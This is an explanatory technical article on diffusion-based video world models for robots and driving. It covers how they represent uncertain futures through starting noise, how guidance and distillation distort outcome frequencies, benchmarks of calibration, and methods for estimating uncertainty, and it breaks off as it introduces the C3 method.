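# Diffusion-based video world models: how they represent uncertainty and whether they can be steered toward adverse but plausible futures

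## What is a diffusion video world model?

A video world model is a learned model that generates video of what may happen next, given recent camera frames and a planned sequence of actions. For example, a robot arm may be about to drop an open bag of coffee beans from high above a table. The bag may land with the beans still inside, or it may tip and scatter them. The model generates a short clip of the drop, and running it again with different random numbers may produce a different ending. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this drop with a release close to the table, where a spill is unlikely or does not happen at all, so a robot should prefer the low release. If the model generates only one clip of each action, both clips could show no spill and hide the difference in risk.

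The wider term "world model" covers any learned model of how an environment changes in response to actions. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to an early control system by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an added module predicted future inputs from past inputs and actions. Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea for deep learning in 2018 by training agents entirely inside simulations that a neural network generated.

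For the video case, Seo and colleagues write the definition as

$$\mathbf{o} \sim f_\theta(\,\cdot \mid \mathbf{o}^{\text{hist}}, \mathbf{a})$$

Here $\mathbf{o}^{\text{hist}}$ is the recent past, $\mathbf{a}$ is the planned action sequence, $\mathbf{o}$ is the sequence of future observations, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. $\sim$ means "is a random draw from". So the model defines a conditional distribution, which gives a probability distribution over whole videos for each past and plan. One draw from it is an imagined future. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) adds a language instruction to the conditions, and argues that predicting pixels keeps detail about space and contact (here, whether three beans left the bag) that a compact summary of the scene loses.

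### Models that state their probabilities

Many world models compress each image into a short code, called the latent state, and predict the next code rather than the next image's pixels. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), the forerunner of the Dreamer family of agents, a network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over the next latent state, so the output gives the predicted spread directly. Dreamer kept the general design, which *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes as a deterministic memory joined to a random latent variable. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), DreamerV2 replaced the Gaussian with categorical variables, each of which takes one of a fixed number of classes.

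Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, give the categorical form that DreamerV3 uses. With $s_t$ the current state, $a_t$ the action and $K$ classes, each variable of the next code $z_{t+1}$ has the distribution

$$p(z_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = (1-c)\,\text{softmax}(\ell(s_t, a_t)) + c/K$$

The network outputs raw scores $\ell$, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that sum to one. The small constant $c$ (0.01 in DreamerV3) spreads a little probability evenly across the classes so that none gets zero. With four classes and softmax values of 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 and nearly 0, the resulting probabilities are about 0.696, 0.201, 0.102 and 0.003.

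These numbers apply to latent codes, and no class means "the beans spill". To estimate the chance of a spill, one would still have to sample many sequences of codes and count the spills, or train a separate predictor. But the spread of each single step is available after one pass through the network.

Models of this kind remain in use, and Wen and colleagues experimented on four of them. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which replaces the stated distribution of earlier Dreamer models with a denoising model that generates each frame's representation in four steps.

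This kind of denoising model outputs only samples. Zidan and colleagues classify such "implicit generative dynamics" separately from models with stochastic transitions. The model still implies a probability for the spill, which is the share of random draws that end in one, but the network doesn't output that number. The probability of a given video is also hard to compute. Seo and colleagues note that density estimates for generators with this many dimensions can be intractable or require a prohibitive amount of computation.

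### From noise to video

Diffusion models generate images and video by removing noise. Many video world models work this way because they start from Stable Video Diffusion, a pretrained diffusion model that turns a still image into a short video.

An encoder compresses each frame by a factor of eight in height and width, storing four numbers per cell of the smaller grid. The later steps all operate on these numbers, called latents, and a decoder then turns the result back into ordinary frames.

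**Adding noise.** Training takes a real clip in latent form, $x$, and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x^\tau = \alpha^\tau x + \sigma^\tau \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The index $\tau$ is the noise level, not time in the video. It runs from 0, where the clip is clean, to $T$, where the noise is far stronger than the clip. Some schedules keep $\alpha^2 + \sigma^2 = 1$, scaling down the clip's values as they add noise, while others hold $\alpha$ at 1 and let $\sigma$ grow very large. On the first kind of schedule, at $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.6$, a latent value of 1.5 with a noise value of −0.5 becomes 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9.

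**Training the denoiser.** A network $g_\theta$, the denoiser, receives the noisy clip, the noise level, the history and the actions, and has to recover the noise that went in. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by a factor $w(\tau)$ for each noise level:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, w(\tau)\, \lVert \epsilon - g_\theta(x^\tau, \tau, \mathbf{o}^{\text{hist}}, \mathbf{a}) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

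Some models predict the clean clip instead of the noise. The choice matters little in principle, since either can be calculated from the other. More important here, each training clip shows one outcome, with no label for how likely that outcome was.

**Generating.** To make a new clip, the sampler starts from pure noise, $x^T = \epsilon$, and repeats two operations. It uses the denoiser's guess to estimate the clean clip, then mixes that estimate with the same guessed noise at a slightly lower level:

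$$\hat{x} = \frac{x^\tau - \sigma^\tau g_\theta}{\alpha^\tau}, \qquad x^{\tau-1} = \alpha^{\tau-1}\hat{x} + \sigma^{\tau-1} g_\theta$$

If the denoiser predicts −0.5 for the noise in the earlier value of 0.9, the clean estimate is (0.9 + 0.3)/0.8 = 1.5. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\sigma \approx 0.44$ at the next level, the value moves to about 1.13. Early estimates are rough because almost any clip is compatible with nearly pure noise, and later passes fill in the detail. All frames of the clip are denoised together. The denoiser receives the history and the planned actions at every pass, which makes the result more likely to be a video that continues the given scene under the given plan.

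### The starting noise fixes the video

The two update equations contain no fresh random numbers. For a fixed history and a fixed plan, the finished video is therefore a deterministic function of the noise at the start:

$$\mathbf{o} = f_\theta(\epsilon, \mathbf{o}^{\text{hist}}, \mathbf{a})$$

The same starting noise $\epsilon$ produces the same clip every time, unless the sampler adds new noise at each step, as some diffusion samplers do. One noise vector gives the clip in which the coffee bag lands intact, and another may give the clip in which it spills. Nominal sampling, the ordinary way to use the model, draws $\epsilon$ at random from the Gaussian and accepts whatever video results.

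The noise vector $\epsilon$ selects one of the videos the trained network can generate. It is not a hidden physical cause, and no entry has to represent the number of beans in the bag or the angle at which the bag lands. Any connection between the noise and the world comes entirely from training.

To make a longer video, the model generates a short window, uses its last frame or frames as the new history, and generates the next window from a new noise vector. A 20-second video built from one-second windows therefore depends on twenty noise vectors and on any errors carried over from earlier windows.

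### Two kinds of uncertainty

In the laboratory version of the coffee task, Seo and colleagues have a robot put an open bag of coffee beans into a container, and they count any bean that leaves the bag as a failure. Because the amount of coffee varies and the cameras see only part of the bag, two trials can begin with the same images and the same planned motion but end differently. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which means that several futures are possible given what has been observed. More training clips would not remove it, but weighing the bag might, because the weight would add to what has been observed.

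Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's training data. A model trained on few videos of open bags may generate beans that hang in the air, or bags that never spill, whatever the height. More data helps reduce this kind of uncertainty. Seo and colleagues found that further training on task-relevant clips was important for their model to generate rare events such as spills plausibly. For the open coffee bag task alone, they used 170 human-operated trials, including both successes and failures.

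If ten generated clips disagree, the bag may be unpredictable or the network may be poorly trained on bags, and the clips don't show which. Clips that agree can also be wrong. Training data might contain many closed bags dropped from a height and many open bags set down gently, but no open bags dropped from a height. A model prompted with that missing combination could generate ten intact landings, because the training data covers each condition separately.

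Wen and colleagues make the same point about models that do output explicit probabilities. The distribution shows how widely the predicted outcomes spread but not how much experience supports the prediction, so a sharp prediction can be poorly supported. In their analysis, the standard DreamerV3 formula in effect assigns the same amount of evidence to every transition, including those absent from the training data.

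### Vista and Ctrl-World

Two models recur in the research on steering toward failures, one for driving and one for robot arms. The figures below are for the settings in which Seo and colleagues ran them.

| | Vista | Ctrl-World |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Driving | Robot manipulation |
| Cameras | 1, facing forward | 3, one of them on the wrist |
| Resolution | 576 × 1024 | 192 × 320 per camera |
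| Frames per window | 25, at 10 per second | 5, at 5 per second |
| Values in the starting noise | 921,600 | 57,600 |
| Denoising steps | 50 | 50 |

The number of noise values depends on the size of the compressed video. Vista compresses each frame to a 72 by 128 grid with four numbers per cell, or 36,864 values, so 25 frames take 921,600. Ctrl-World compresses each image to a 24 by 40 grid, also with four numbers per cell, or 3,840 values, so five frames from each of three cameras take 57,600.

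*Vista* (Gao, Yang et al., 2024) is a 2.5-billion-parameter model built on Stable Video Diffusion and trained on about 1,740 hours of driving video. To condition on the past, it replaces noisy latents with the clean latents of up to three past frames. Three frames are the minimum needed to determine position, velocity and acceleration. Without acceleration, a car that is overtaking may suddenly fall behind in the next generated window. The model accepts actions as a steering angle and speed, a planned trajectory, a goal point, or a command such as "turn left".

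*Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also starts from Stable Video Diffusion. The model was trained on DROID, a collection of 95,599 robot trajectories from 564 scenes, including about 19,000 failed attempts. It generates all three camera views together, because models with a single view tend to show impossible contacts, such as an object snapping into the gripper before the gripper has touched it. It uses seven past frames and ties every frame to the arm's pose at that moment, so motions a few centimetres apart produce visibly different videos.

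Seo and colleagues trained both models further before using them. They trained Vista on data that included dashcam collisions, and Ctrl-World on 100 to 250 trajectories for each of six tasks. Their results are therefore for these retrained versions, not the originals.

### Uses in 2026

Much of the demand for world models comes from people who build policies, the programs that turn camera images and instructions into actions. They can test a policy without hardware by running it on generated video. The policy proposes a motion, the world model generates the resulting frames, and the policy uses them to choose its next motion. Guo and colleagues tested three public policies this way and on a real arm. How well each policy followed instructions in generated video closely tracked how well it followed them on the real arm. Task success matched less well. The model underestimated it, partly because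 it renders collisions, sliding and rotation imprecisely and sometimes fails to reproduce a real policy's retries after a failed grasp. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to Google's own robot policies and its Veo video model.

World models can also help choose between actions. Gao and colleagues generate several videos of the same scene and plan, each from a different noise vector, and give the plan a higher reward the less the videos vary. Across 1,500 cases from a driving dataset that Vista had not trained on, the average reward fell as the plan moved away from the recorded trajectory. The method relies on the observation that generated videos vary more in unfamiliar conditions, which would not hold for the ten intact coffee bags.

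The third use is making training data. Guo and colleagues generated 400 trajectories per task, had people pick out the 25 to 50 that succeeded, and trained a policy further on those. Its success rate on unfamiliar objects and instructions rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. In Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning inside the model. That policy was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone.

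Slow generation limits these applications. One 2.5-second Vista clip takes one to two minutes to generate on a single H100, a high-end data-centre chip, so most work with the large video models happens offline rather than while a robot is moving. Dreamer 4 runs in real time on one chip, but in a video game. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) lists predictions that respect physics among the open problems. Seo and colleagues point out that most of these applications also rely on nominal sampling, which can miss a rare spill or collision unless it produces a very large number of clips.

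## How does it represent several possible futures?

With a deterministic sampler, each starting noise vector leads to exactly one video. An outcome that shows in the video, such as a spill, therefore corresponds to a set of noise vectors: all those whose videos contain a spill. The model's probability of a spill is the share of random Gaussian draws that land in this set:

$$P_\theta(\text{spill} \mid \mathbf{o}^{\text{hist}}, \mathbf{a}) = \Pr_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\left[\, f_\theta(\epsilon, \mathbf{o}^{\text{hist}}, \mathbf{a}) \text{ shows a spill} \,\right]$$

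The sampler carries the Gaussian distribution over noise into a distribution over videos, which mathematicians call a pushforward.

### A future with two outcomes

A very small case shows how this works. Suppose the future is a single number $x$, which is +1 (safe) with probability 0.9 or −1 (failure) with probability 0.1. The noisy version is $y = \alpha x + \sigma \epsilon$. A denoiser trained on squared error does best if it returns the average of the futures that could have produced $y$, weighted by their probabilities. Bayes' rule puts the odds of +1 against −1 at $9\,e^{2\alpha y/\sigma^2}$, so the ideal estimate of the clean future is

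$$\hat{x}(y) = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha y}{\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9\right)$$

At the start, $\alpha$ is zero, so $y$ is pure noise and contains no information about $x$. The formula then gives 0.8 for any value of $y$, which is the average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) and not the value of either possible future.

The table follows two starting values, −1.5 and −1.0, through a sampler that takes very small steps. It shows the denoiser's estimate of the finished future along the way.

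| Noise level | Estimate, starting from −1.5 | Estimate, starting from −1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0, σ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| α = 0.6, σ = 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| α = 0.8, σ = 0.6 | −0.33 | 0.75 |
| α = 0.95, σ = 0.31 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Both paths start with the same estimate, a useless average of the two outcomes. As the noise falls, the position of $y$ indicates more clearly which outcome it is heading for, and the estimate on each path settles on that outcome.

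We can also work out exactly which starting noise values lead to failure. The current value and noise level determine the rest of the path, so two paths that met would stay together, and paths from different starting values never cross. The sampler therefore preserves order, and the lowest 10% of starting values become the lowest 10% of finished futures, which are the failures. If the starting noise is a standard Gaussian, these are the values below −1.28.

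A real clip is generated from many thousands of noise values, which have no single order to preserve, so the region of noise vectors that produces spills can have any shape or be split into several pieces. Whatever its shape, the probability of a spill is the region's share of the Gaussian. Changing the plan also changes the region. With a lower release height, some noise vectors that used to produce spills will produce intact landings.

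Plans vary a lot in how much of the future they leave open. In *DriftWorld*'s (2026) tests of a fast video world model, the instruction "slide the blue cube above the blue triangle" led to several different gripper paths, one for each noise input. When the model receives the actions themselves, *DriftWorld* describes the future path as largely determined. The remaining uncertainty is in things such as how beans shift in a bag or what another driver does, and these differences may be small when measured in pixels.

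### One-step predictions are averages

If the sampler stopped after its first estimate, every starting value in the example would give 0.8. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in DIAMOND, a diffusion world model for Atari games. In Boxing, the model receives the actions of the white player, which the agent controls, but it can't predict the black player's movements. With one denoising step, the white player is sharp and the black player is a blur of the positions it might take. With more steps, the black player also appears sharply, in one position. One step was enough in Breakout, where the next frame follows from the current one and the action. Alonso and colleagues used three steps in all their experiments.

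Sampling in few steps can also distort the probabilities, even with the same ideal denoiser. If it jumps from pure noise to $\alpha = 0.8$ and then straight to its final estimate, only 2.9% of draws end below zero, instead of 10%, and many others end somewhere between the two outcomes. The first jump moves every value towards the same average of 0.8, so most draws that should have been failures end up on the safe side.

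Models that predict the next frame by plain regression always have this problem. *A Frame is Worth One Token* (2026) describes a way around it that still needs only one pass through the network. The model draws several noise inputs and makes one prediction from each, and training corrects only the prediction closest to what happened. This method, called Best-of-Many, encourages the model to produce different futures from different noise.

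It does not, however, encourage the right frequencies. Assume that every prediction is either +1 or −1, and let $q$ be the share of noise that gives a failure. With $K$ predictions per training clip, all $K$ miss a safe future with probability $q^K$ and a failure with probability $(1-q)^K$. If failures happen one time in ten, the expected loss is proportional to $0.9\,q^K + 0.1\,(1-q)^K$. With sixteen predictions, this loss is lowest when $q$ is about 0.46, so failures would appear in almost half the samples. The samples would badly overstate the risk, though they can be useful to someone who only wants to see what might go wrong.

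### What one can read out of the model

Samples are the easiest output to get. To estimate the probability of an event, one generates $K$ clips and calculates the share that contain it. The standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, where $p$ is the event's true probability under the model. If $p$ is 10%, the standard error with 50 clips is about 4 percentage points. With only 10 clips, there is a 35% chance that none contains the event. Generating 50 clips at Vista's speed takes roughly an hour or more.

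One can also calculate a likelihood for a particular finished video, at a much higher cost. Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, do this for a diffusion model of the global atmosphere. The method runs the sampler backwards, from the finished sample $x^0$ to the noise $x^T$ that would have produced it, and applies the change-of-variables formula:

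$$\log p(x^0) = \log p(x^T) + \int_0^T \nabla \cdot v_\theta(x^\tau, \tau)\, d\tau$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the velocity at which the sample moves as the noise level $\tau$ rises, and its divergence $\nabla \cdot v_\theta$ measures how fast neighbouring points spread apart. If the sampler squeezes a small region of noise to half its volume while generating a video, the density doubles and the integral contributes ln 2, or about 0.69.

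Computing the divergence exactly takes a separate derivative for every dimension, which for Vista means 921,600 at each step. A faster method draws a random vector $r$ with independent standard Gaussian entries and uses the identity $\nabla \cdot v = \mathbb{E}[r^\top (\nabla v)\, r]$. Each draw needs only one derivative calculation but gives a noisy estimate. Manshausen and colleagues averaged a few of these estimates at each of 56 steps.

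A robot's designers would want to know the probability of a spill, but even an accurate density applies only to one exact video, including the grain of the table and the position of each bean. An enormous number of possible videos show a spill, and its probability is the integral of the density over all of them. Manshausen and colleagues also warn that densities can be counterintuitive, because generative models sometimes assign higher values to data from a different dataset than to data like their own training set. To relate density to extreme temperatures, they trained a separate model only on Antarctic surface temperature, so that the rest of the atmosphere would not obscure the relationship.

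In practice, the probability of an event is estimated by counting the samples in which it occurs. Methods for very rare events combine steered samples with probability densities and need extra care.

### Guidance changes the odds

Counting gives the probability under the sampler as someone has set it up, and a common setting called classifier-free guidance changes the odds. During training, the model sometimes receives a clip without its condition (a text prompt, say, or a plan), so that one network learns to predict noise both with the condition, $g_c$, and without it, $g_\varnothing$. The sampler then computes both predictions and extrapolates:

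$$g_w = g_\varnothing + w\,(g_c - g_\varnothing)$$

At $w = 1$ this is the ordinary conditional prediction. Larger values amplify the difference the condition makes, which usually gives cleaner videos that follow the prompt more closely.

Suppose that in the two-outcome example the futures are equally likely without the condition, and that the condition makes the safe future 90% likely and failure 10% likely. At $w = 2$, the first estimate from pure noise is 1.6, which is beyond either possible future. Following the guided path in small steps moves the failure cut from −1.28 to about −2.37, and failures fall from 10% of draws to just under 1%. Guidance can also make failures too common, because if an action makes failure more likely than it is in general, guidance exaggerates that increase. The share of failures among guided samples is therefore not the probability that the model learned.

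Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *CaliBench*, measured how guidance affects the outcomes of a rolling die. They generated 32 videos at each of seven guidance scales with Cosmos3-Super, a video model from the chip maker NVIDIA, and used a vision-language model to identify the face that came up. They compared the results with a fair die using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Here, it is the share of probability that would have to move from some faces to others to match a fair die.

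| Guidance scale | Readable videos | Distance from a fair die |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 66% | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 78% | 0.17 |
| 3.0 | 97% | 0.34 |
| 4.5 | 100% | 0.26 |
| 6.0 (default) | 97% | 0.31 |
| 7.5 | 100% | 0.45 |
| 9.0 | 100% | 0.51 |

A fair die rolled 32 times would show a distance of about 0.16 by chance alone, so the results at the two lowest scales are consistent with fairness. They are weak evidence for it, though, because only 21 and 25 rolls were readable. From scale 3.0 upwards, face six almost disappears and the rolls concentrate on one and five, the two faces visible in the starting image. Lowering the guidance brings the other faces back, but at scale 1.0 about a third of the videos end without a readable die. Sadeghi and colleagues could not repeat the test on the other five models in their study because the public interfaces offer no control over guidance.

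### Distillation drops rare outcomes

Fifty denoising steps are slow, so developers often train a second model, the student, to produce similar results in about four. This is distillation, and the original model is the teacher. A popular version, distribution matching distillation, tries to minimise the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's distribution $q$ and the teacher's distribution $p$:

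$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

The average covers only the student's own samples, so it penalises videos to which the teacher assigns low probability but leaves out videos that the student never generates. In the two-outcome example, a student that always returns +1 incurs a penalty of only ln(1/0.9), or 0.105. If the failure had a probability of 1%, the penalty for dropping it would be 0.01. A perfect match would still score better, at zero, but the penalty for dropping an outcome shrinks as the outcome gets rarer. With $p$ and $q$ swapped (the forward divergence), the penalty for dropping any possible outcome is infinite.

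Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, measured this loss of diversity on Wan2.1, an open text-to-video model. They generated eight videos for each of 320 prompts and compared the videos' features in a pretrained vision network, using a score that is near zero when the videos are similar. The 50-step teacher scored 0.50 and a four-step student scored 0.34. In a separate test on an image model, they replaced only the student's first step, running the teacher over the same stretch. This gave 91% of the gain in diversity that they got from replacing steps. The two-step calculation above suggests that the first step matters so much because it starts from pure noise, where the estimate is mostly an average over all outcomes.

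Tang and colleagues' repair, ReSeed, adds a small trained correction to the first step only. It raised the video student's diversity score from 0.34 to 0.43 but reduced image quality and movement. They caution that more varied features alone do not show better coverage of what the prompt describes. For example, four videos of a bag landing intact on four differently lit tables would score as diverse, even though the outcome is the same in each.

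Other repairs change the training objective. According to *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026), the collapse is considerably more severe in video than in images because video has many more dimensions. Its method uses real video in a short extra round of training. Tang and colleagues tested the released model and found it slightly more diverse than the ordinary student when measured with one set of features, and no more diverse with another. *DistillAlign* (2026) lists several video methods that add a forward divergence to the usual reverse one to penalize dropped outcomes more heavily.

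Vista and Ctrl-World use 50 steps and so avoid this particular loss, but it becomes a concern in a version fast enough to run alongside a robot.

### Long videos carry the first window forward

In a long video, the variety in a later window can come from two places: fresh noise in that window, or differences between the histories that earlier windows supply. The law of total variance separates them. With $\phi$ for the features of a window and $C$ for its history,

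$$\text{Var}[\phi] = \mathbb{E}_C\big[\text{Var}[\phi \mid C]\big] + \text{Var}_C\big[\mathbb{E}[\phi \mid C]\big]$$

The first term is the variance among continuations of the same history, and the second is the variance due to differences between histories. *Uncertainty DMD* (Duan, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) estimated both for a distilled text-to-video model by taking 100 prompts, generating eight histories for each, and continuing every history eight times with different noise. Depending on the history's length, 94% to 97% of the variance came from the history, and the remaining 3% to 6% came from the fresh noise.

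They then mixed teacher and student within the same video and measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of clearly different videos in a set. The score was 4.9 with the teacher throughout. Using the student for everything after the first window lowered it only to 4.6. Using the student for the first window alone lowered it to 3.6, the same as using the student throughout. In this experiment, distillation caused the loss of variety, and the loss persisted because generated frames were fed back into the model.

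Duan and colleagues restored much of the variety by slightly altering the noise level the model receives for its first step and by adding noise to windows before they enter the history. The distilled model's score rose from 3.6 to 4.7. However, nothing in the method ensures that the added variety reflects how often different futures actually occur.

The 94% figure may not carry over to robots. A text-to-video model must generate the whole scene in its first window, while a robot's cameras supply the scene. For the robot, the uncertain moment may come later, when the bag hits the table. A robot model needs fresh noise to have an effect at that point. If the effect is as small as in this experiment, the samples could include almost no spills.

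Small errors in probability also grow over long videos. If a failure has an independent 1% chance of occurring in each second, it has an 18% chance of occurring within 20 seconds. If the model's chance is 0.5% per second instead, its chance over 20 seconds is about 10%.

Errors in the images also accumulate. Alonso and colleagues ran Atari world models for up to 1,000 frames and found that a standard diffusion design with ten or fewer denoising steps soon produced images unlike anything in the game. A different training target kept the images stable. When videos drift, the differences between them may come from accumulated error and be poor evidence of what could happen.

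### Do the frequencies match the real world?

Two benchmarks from August 2026 test whether video models produce outcomes at the right frequencies, using events whose real probabilities are known. Sadeghi and colleagues gave six leading video models nine scenes, including dice, cards, a roulette wheel and a ball rolling into a symmetric fork, and generated 32 videos of each. Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough readable videos to test, 28 differed significantly from the true distribution. The models usually produced a few outcomes too often. In Google's Veo 3.1 videos, the die landed on the same face every time. With 32 videos, the test can detect only large errors, so the other 16 combinations may also be inaccurate.

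*PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models with 50 videos per scene. On the 25 scenes with known probabilities, the average distance between the models' outcome frequencies and the true probabilities was 0.31. Perfect models would have scored about 0.08 because of chance. Doubling the number of videos to 100 revealed more of the possible outcomes for three of four models, but the frequency errors stayed about the same. Automatic labelling adds some uncertainty, since the labels agreed with a clear human verdict on 81% of videos. Some errors are hard to attribute to labelling, however. For example, adding a suggestive sign to a board of pegs changed where the ball landed in the videos, even though a sign would not affect a real ball.

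Both benchmarks use general video models that continue an image according to a text prompt. Neither includes Vista or Ctrl-World, or gives any model the planned motion of a robot or car as input. The results suggest that models that take such input could have similar problems, but do not test whether they do.

A model that rarely produces an outcome may still be able to produce it. In videos from ByteDance's SeeDance-2.0, the die landed on two only 3% of the time with an ordinary prompt, but 60% of the time when the prompt asked for a two. In videos from Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0, it never landed on two, even when the prompt asked for it. It is hard to tell from ordinary samples alone whether a small region of noise leads to an outcome or none does.

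One way to explore small regions with a limited number of clips is to stop the starting noises from resembling each other. *Couple to Control* (2026) draws $m$ noise vectors, subtracts their average from each, and rescales:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_i = \sqrt{\frac{m}{m-1}}\left(\epsilon_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \epsilon_j\right)$$

Each vector is still an ordinary Gaussian draw, so the expected share of failures stays the same, which is an advantage over methods that add variety by changing the model. But the gain can be small. With $m = 2$, the two vectors are exact opposites, and in the two-outcome example the chance of at least one failure in a pair rises from 19% to 20%. Pu and colleagues tried groups of five on three video models. The share of possible outcomes that appeared in 50 videos rose on all three, from 55% to 64% in the best case.

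Changing the training data can change how often a model generates each outcome. Pu and colleagues adapted the video model Wan2.2 on clips of a pencil falling left or right, in five different proportions. When 80% of the training clips showed left falls, an upright pencil fell left in 98% of readable videos, though it should fall left in half. When 20% did, the upright pencil fell left in 32%, which is closer, but a pencil already leaning left fell left only half the time. No mixture got both pencils right, because changing the training proportions shifted the odds in every scene together.

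This applies to the versions of Vista and Ctrl-World that Seo and colleagues used, because they had added collisions and failed trials to the training data. A model may need such examples to generate these events at all, but the share of failures among its samples may then partly reflect how many were added.

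## Can it tell when its own predictions are unreliable?

Generated videos can show outcomes at the wrong frequencies, so users need a warning when the videos are unreliable. Agreement among samples doesn't establish that they are reliable, because they all come from the same trained network and can share its errors, as with the ten intact coffee bags.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes how this can happen in a maze that the model did not train on. The encoder and decoder may reproduce the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data. The error is present before the model predicts anything, so every sampled future takes place in the wrong maze.

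Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty by treating the network's weights $\theta$ as uncertain, since other weights might have fitted the training data about as well. Take an outcome $o$ that is 1 if the beans spill and 0 if they don't. Its variance splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(o) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\text{Var}(o \mid \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[o \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

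Suppose someone trains ten networks on the same clips, and eight of them never generate a spill while two always do. Across all ten, the spill rate is 20% and the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, all of it epistemic. Sampling from just one of these networks would show none of this variance, because it can only measure variation within that network. If each network instead generated a spill in 20% of its clips, the variance would still be 0.16, but all of it would be aleatoric.

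The spread of samples can still be a useful warning sign. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter version of Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated tasks and measured how much its predictions varied with the noise, relative to the amount of motion in the scene. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, this spread tracked prediction error, with an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80. Errors were concentrated where training data was thin, and samples tended to disagree there too. However, the sequences came from the same 200 tasks as the training data, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether the result holds for real robots or much larger models. Even with a correlation this high, all the samples for some sequences could share the same error.

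### S-QUBED: splitting the uncertainty of a text prompt

Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025) describe *How Confident are Video Models?* as the first attempt to quantify the uncertainty of video models. Their method, S-QUBED, needs only a text-to-video model's outputs, so it also works on closed commercial models.

The method assumes that a video comes about in two steps. A short prompt $\ell$, such as "a cat doing something", leads to a detailed prompt $Z$, such as one about a cat licking its paws, and the detailed prompt leads to a video $V$. With $h$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, S-QUBED calculates

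$$h(V \mid \ell) = \underbrace{h(V \mid Z)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{h(Z \mid \ell)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

To estimate these quantities, S-QUBED has a language model write ten detailed prompts that fit the short one, and has the video model generate ten videos from each. Other networks convert the prompts and videos into embeddings, vectors that lie close together when their contents are similar. S-QUBED fits a simple distribution to each set of vectors and calculates that distribution's entropy. Widely scattered prompts mean that the request was vague. S-QUBED attributes scatter among videos from the same detailed prompt to the video model's lack of knowledge.

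The sum is the joint entropy of the detailed prompt and the video. It equals the entropy of the video alone only if the detailed prompt can be worked out from the video.

The labels are a bigger problem for predicting physical events. A detailed prompt for a die roll doesn't determine which face comes up, so even a perfect model would produce varied videos, and S-QUBED would count the variation as epistemic, meaning a lack of knowledge. It would do the same with the unpredictable movement of the beans, because the robot's planned motion is not a vague request. S-QUBED could also miss a real lack of knowledge. The paper's opening example is a request for a video of "Jeff Einstein", for which the model showed Albert Einstein. If the model did that every time, the videos would be similar and the epistemic score would be low despite the mistake.

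To test the scores, Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar checked whether tasks with higher uncertainty had less accurate videos. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair among $n$ tasks:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs that uncertainty and accuracy put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. A useful uncertainty score should give a negative $\tau$. To choose an accuracy measure for this test, the researchers first ranked ten tasks by how vague the prompts were and compared four candidate measures against that ranking. Only similarity in CLIP, a network that embeds images by their content, was significantly related to vagueness. The other three measures compare videos by their visual details.

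They then ran S-QUBED on NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2, with prompts from two video collections, Panda-70M and VidGen-1M, and released a dataset of about 40,000 generated videos. Total uncertainty was negatively correlated with accuracy at the 99% confidence level on Panda-70M, but only at 89.9% on VidGen-1M, below the usual 95% standard. They also tested the aleatoric and epistemic scores separately on each collection, using tasks where the other score was close to zero. Of these four tests, only the one for epistemic uncertainty on Panda-70M passed the 95% level. The results support using total uncertainty to rank prompts roughly, but not as a probability of error. The evidence for separating it into aleatoric and epistemic parts is weaker.

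### C3: a confidence score for each part of the video

S-QUBED needs a hundred videos to produce one score for a whole task. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin et al., 2025) introduces C3, which scores each part of a single video as the model generates it. C3 works with models that take a robot's actions as input, so its setting is closer to those of Vista and Ctrl-World.

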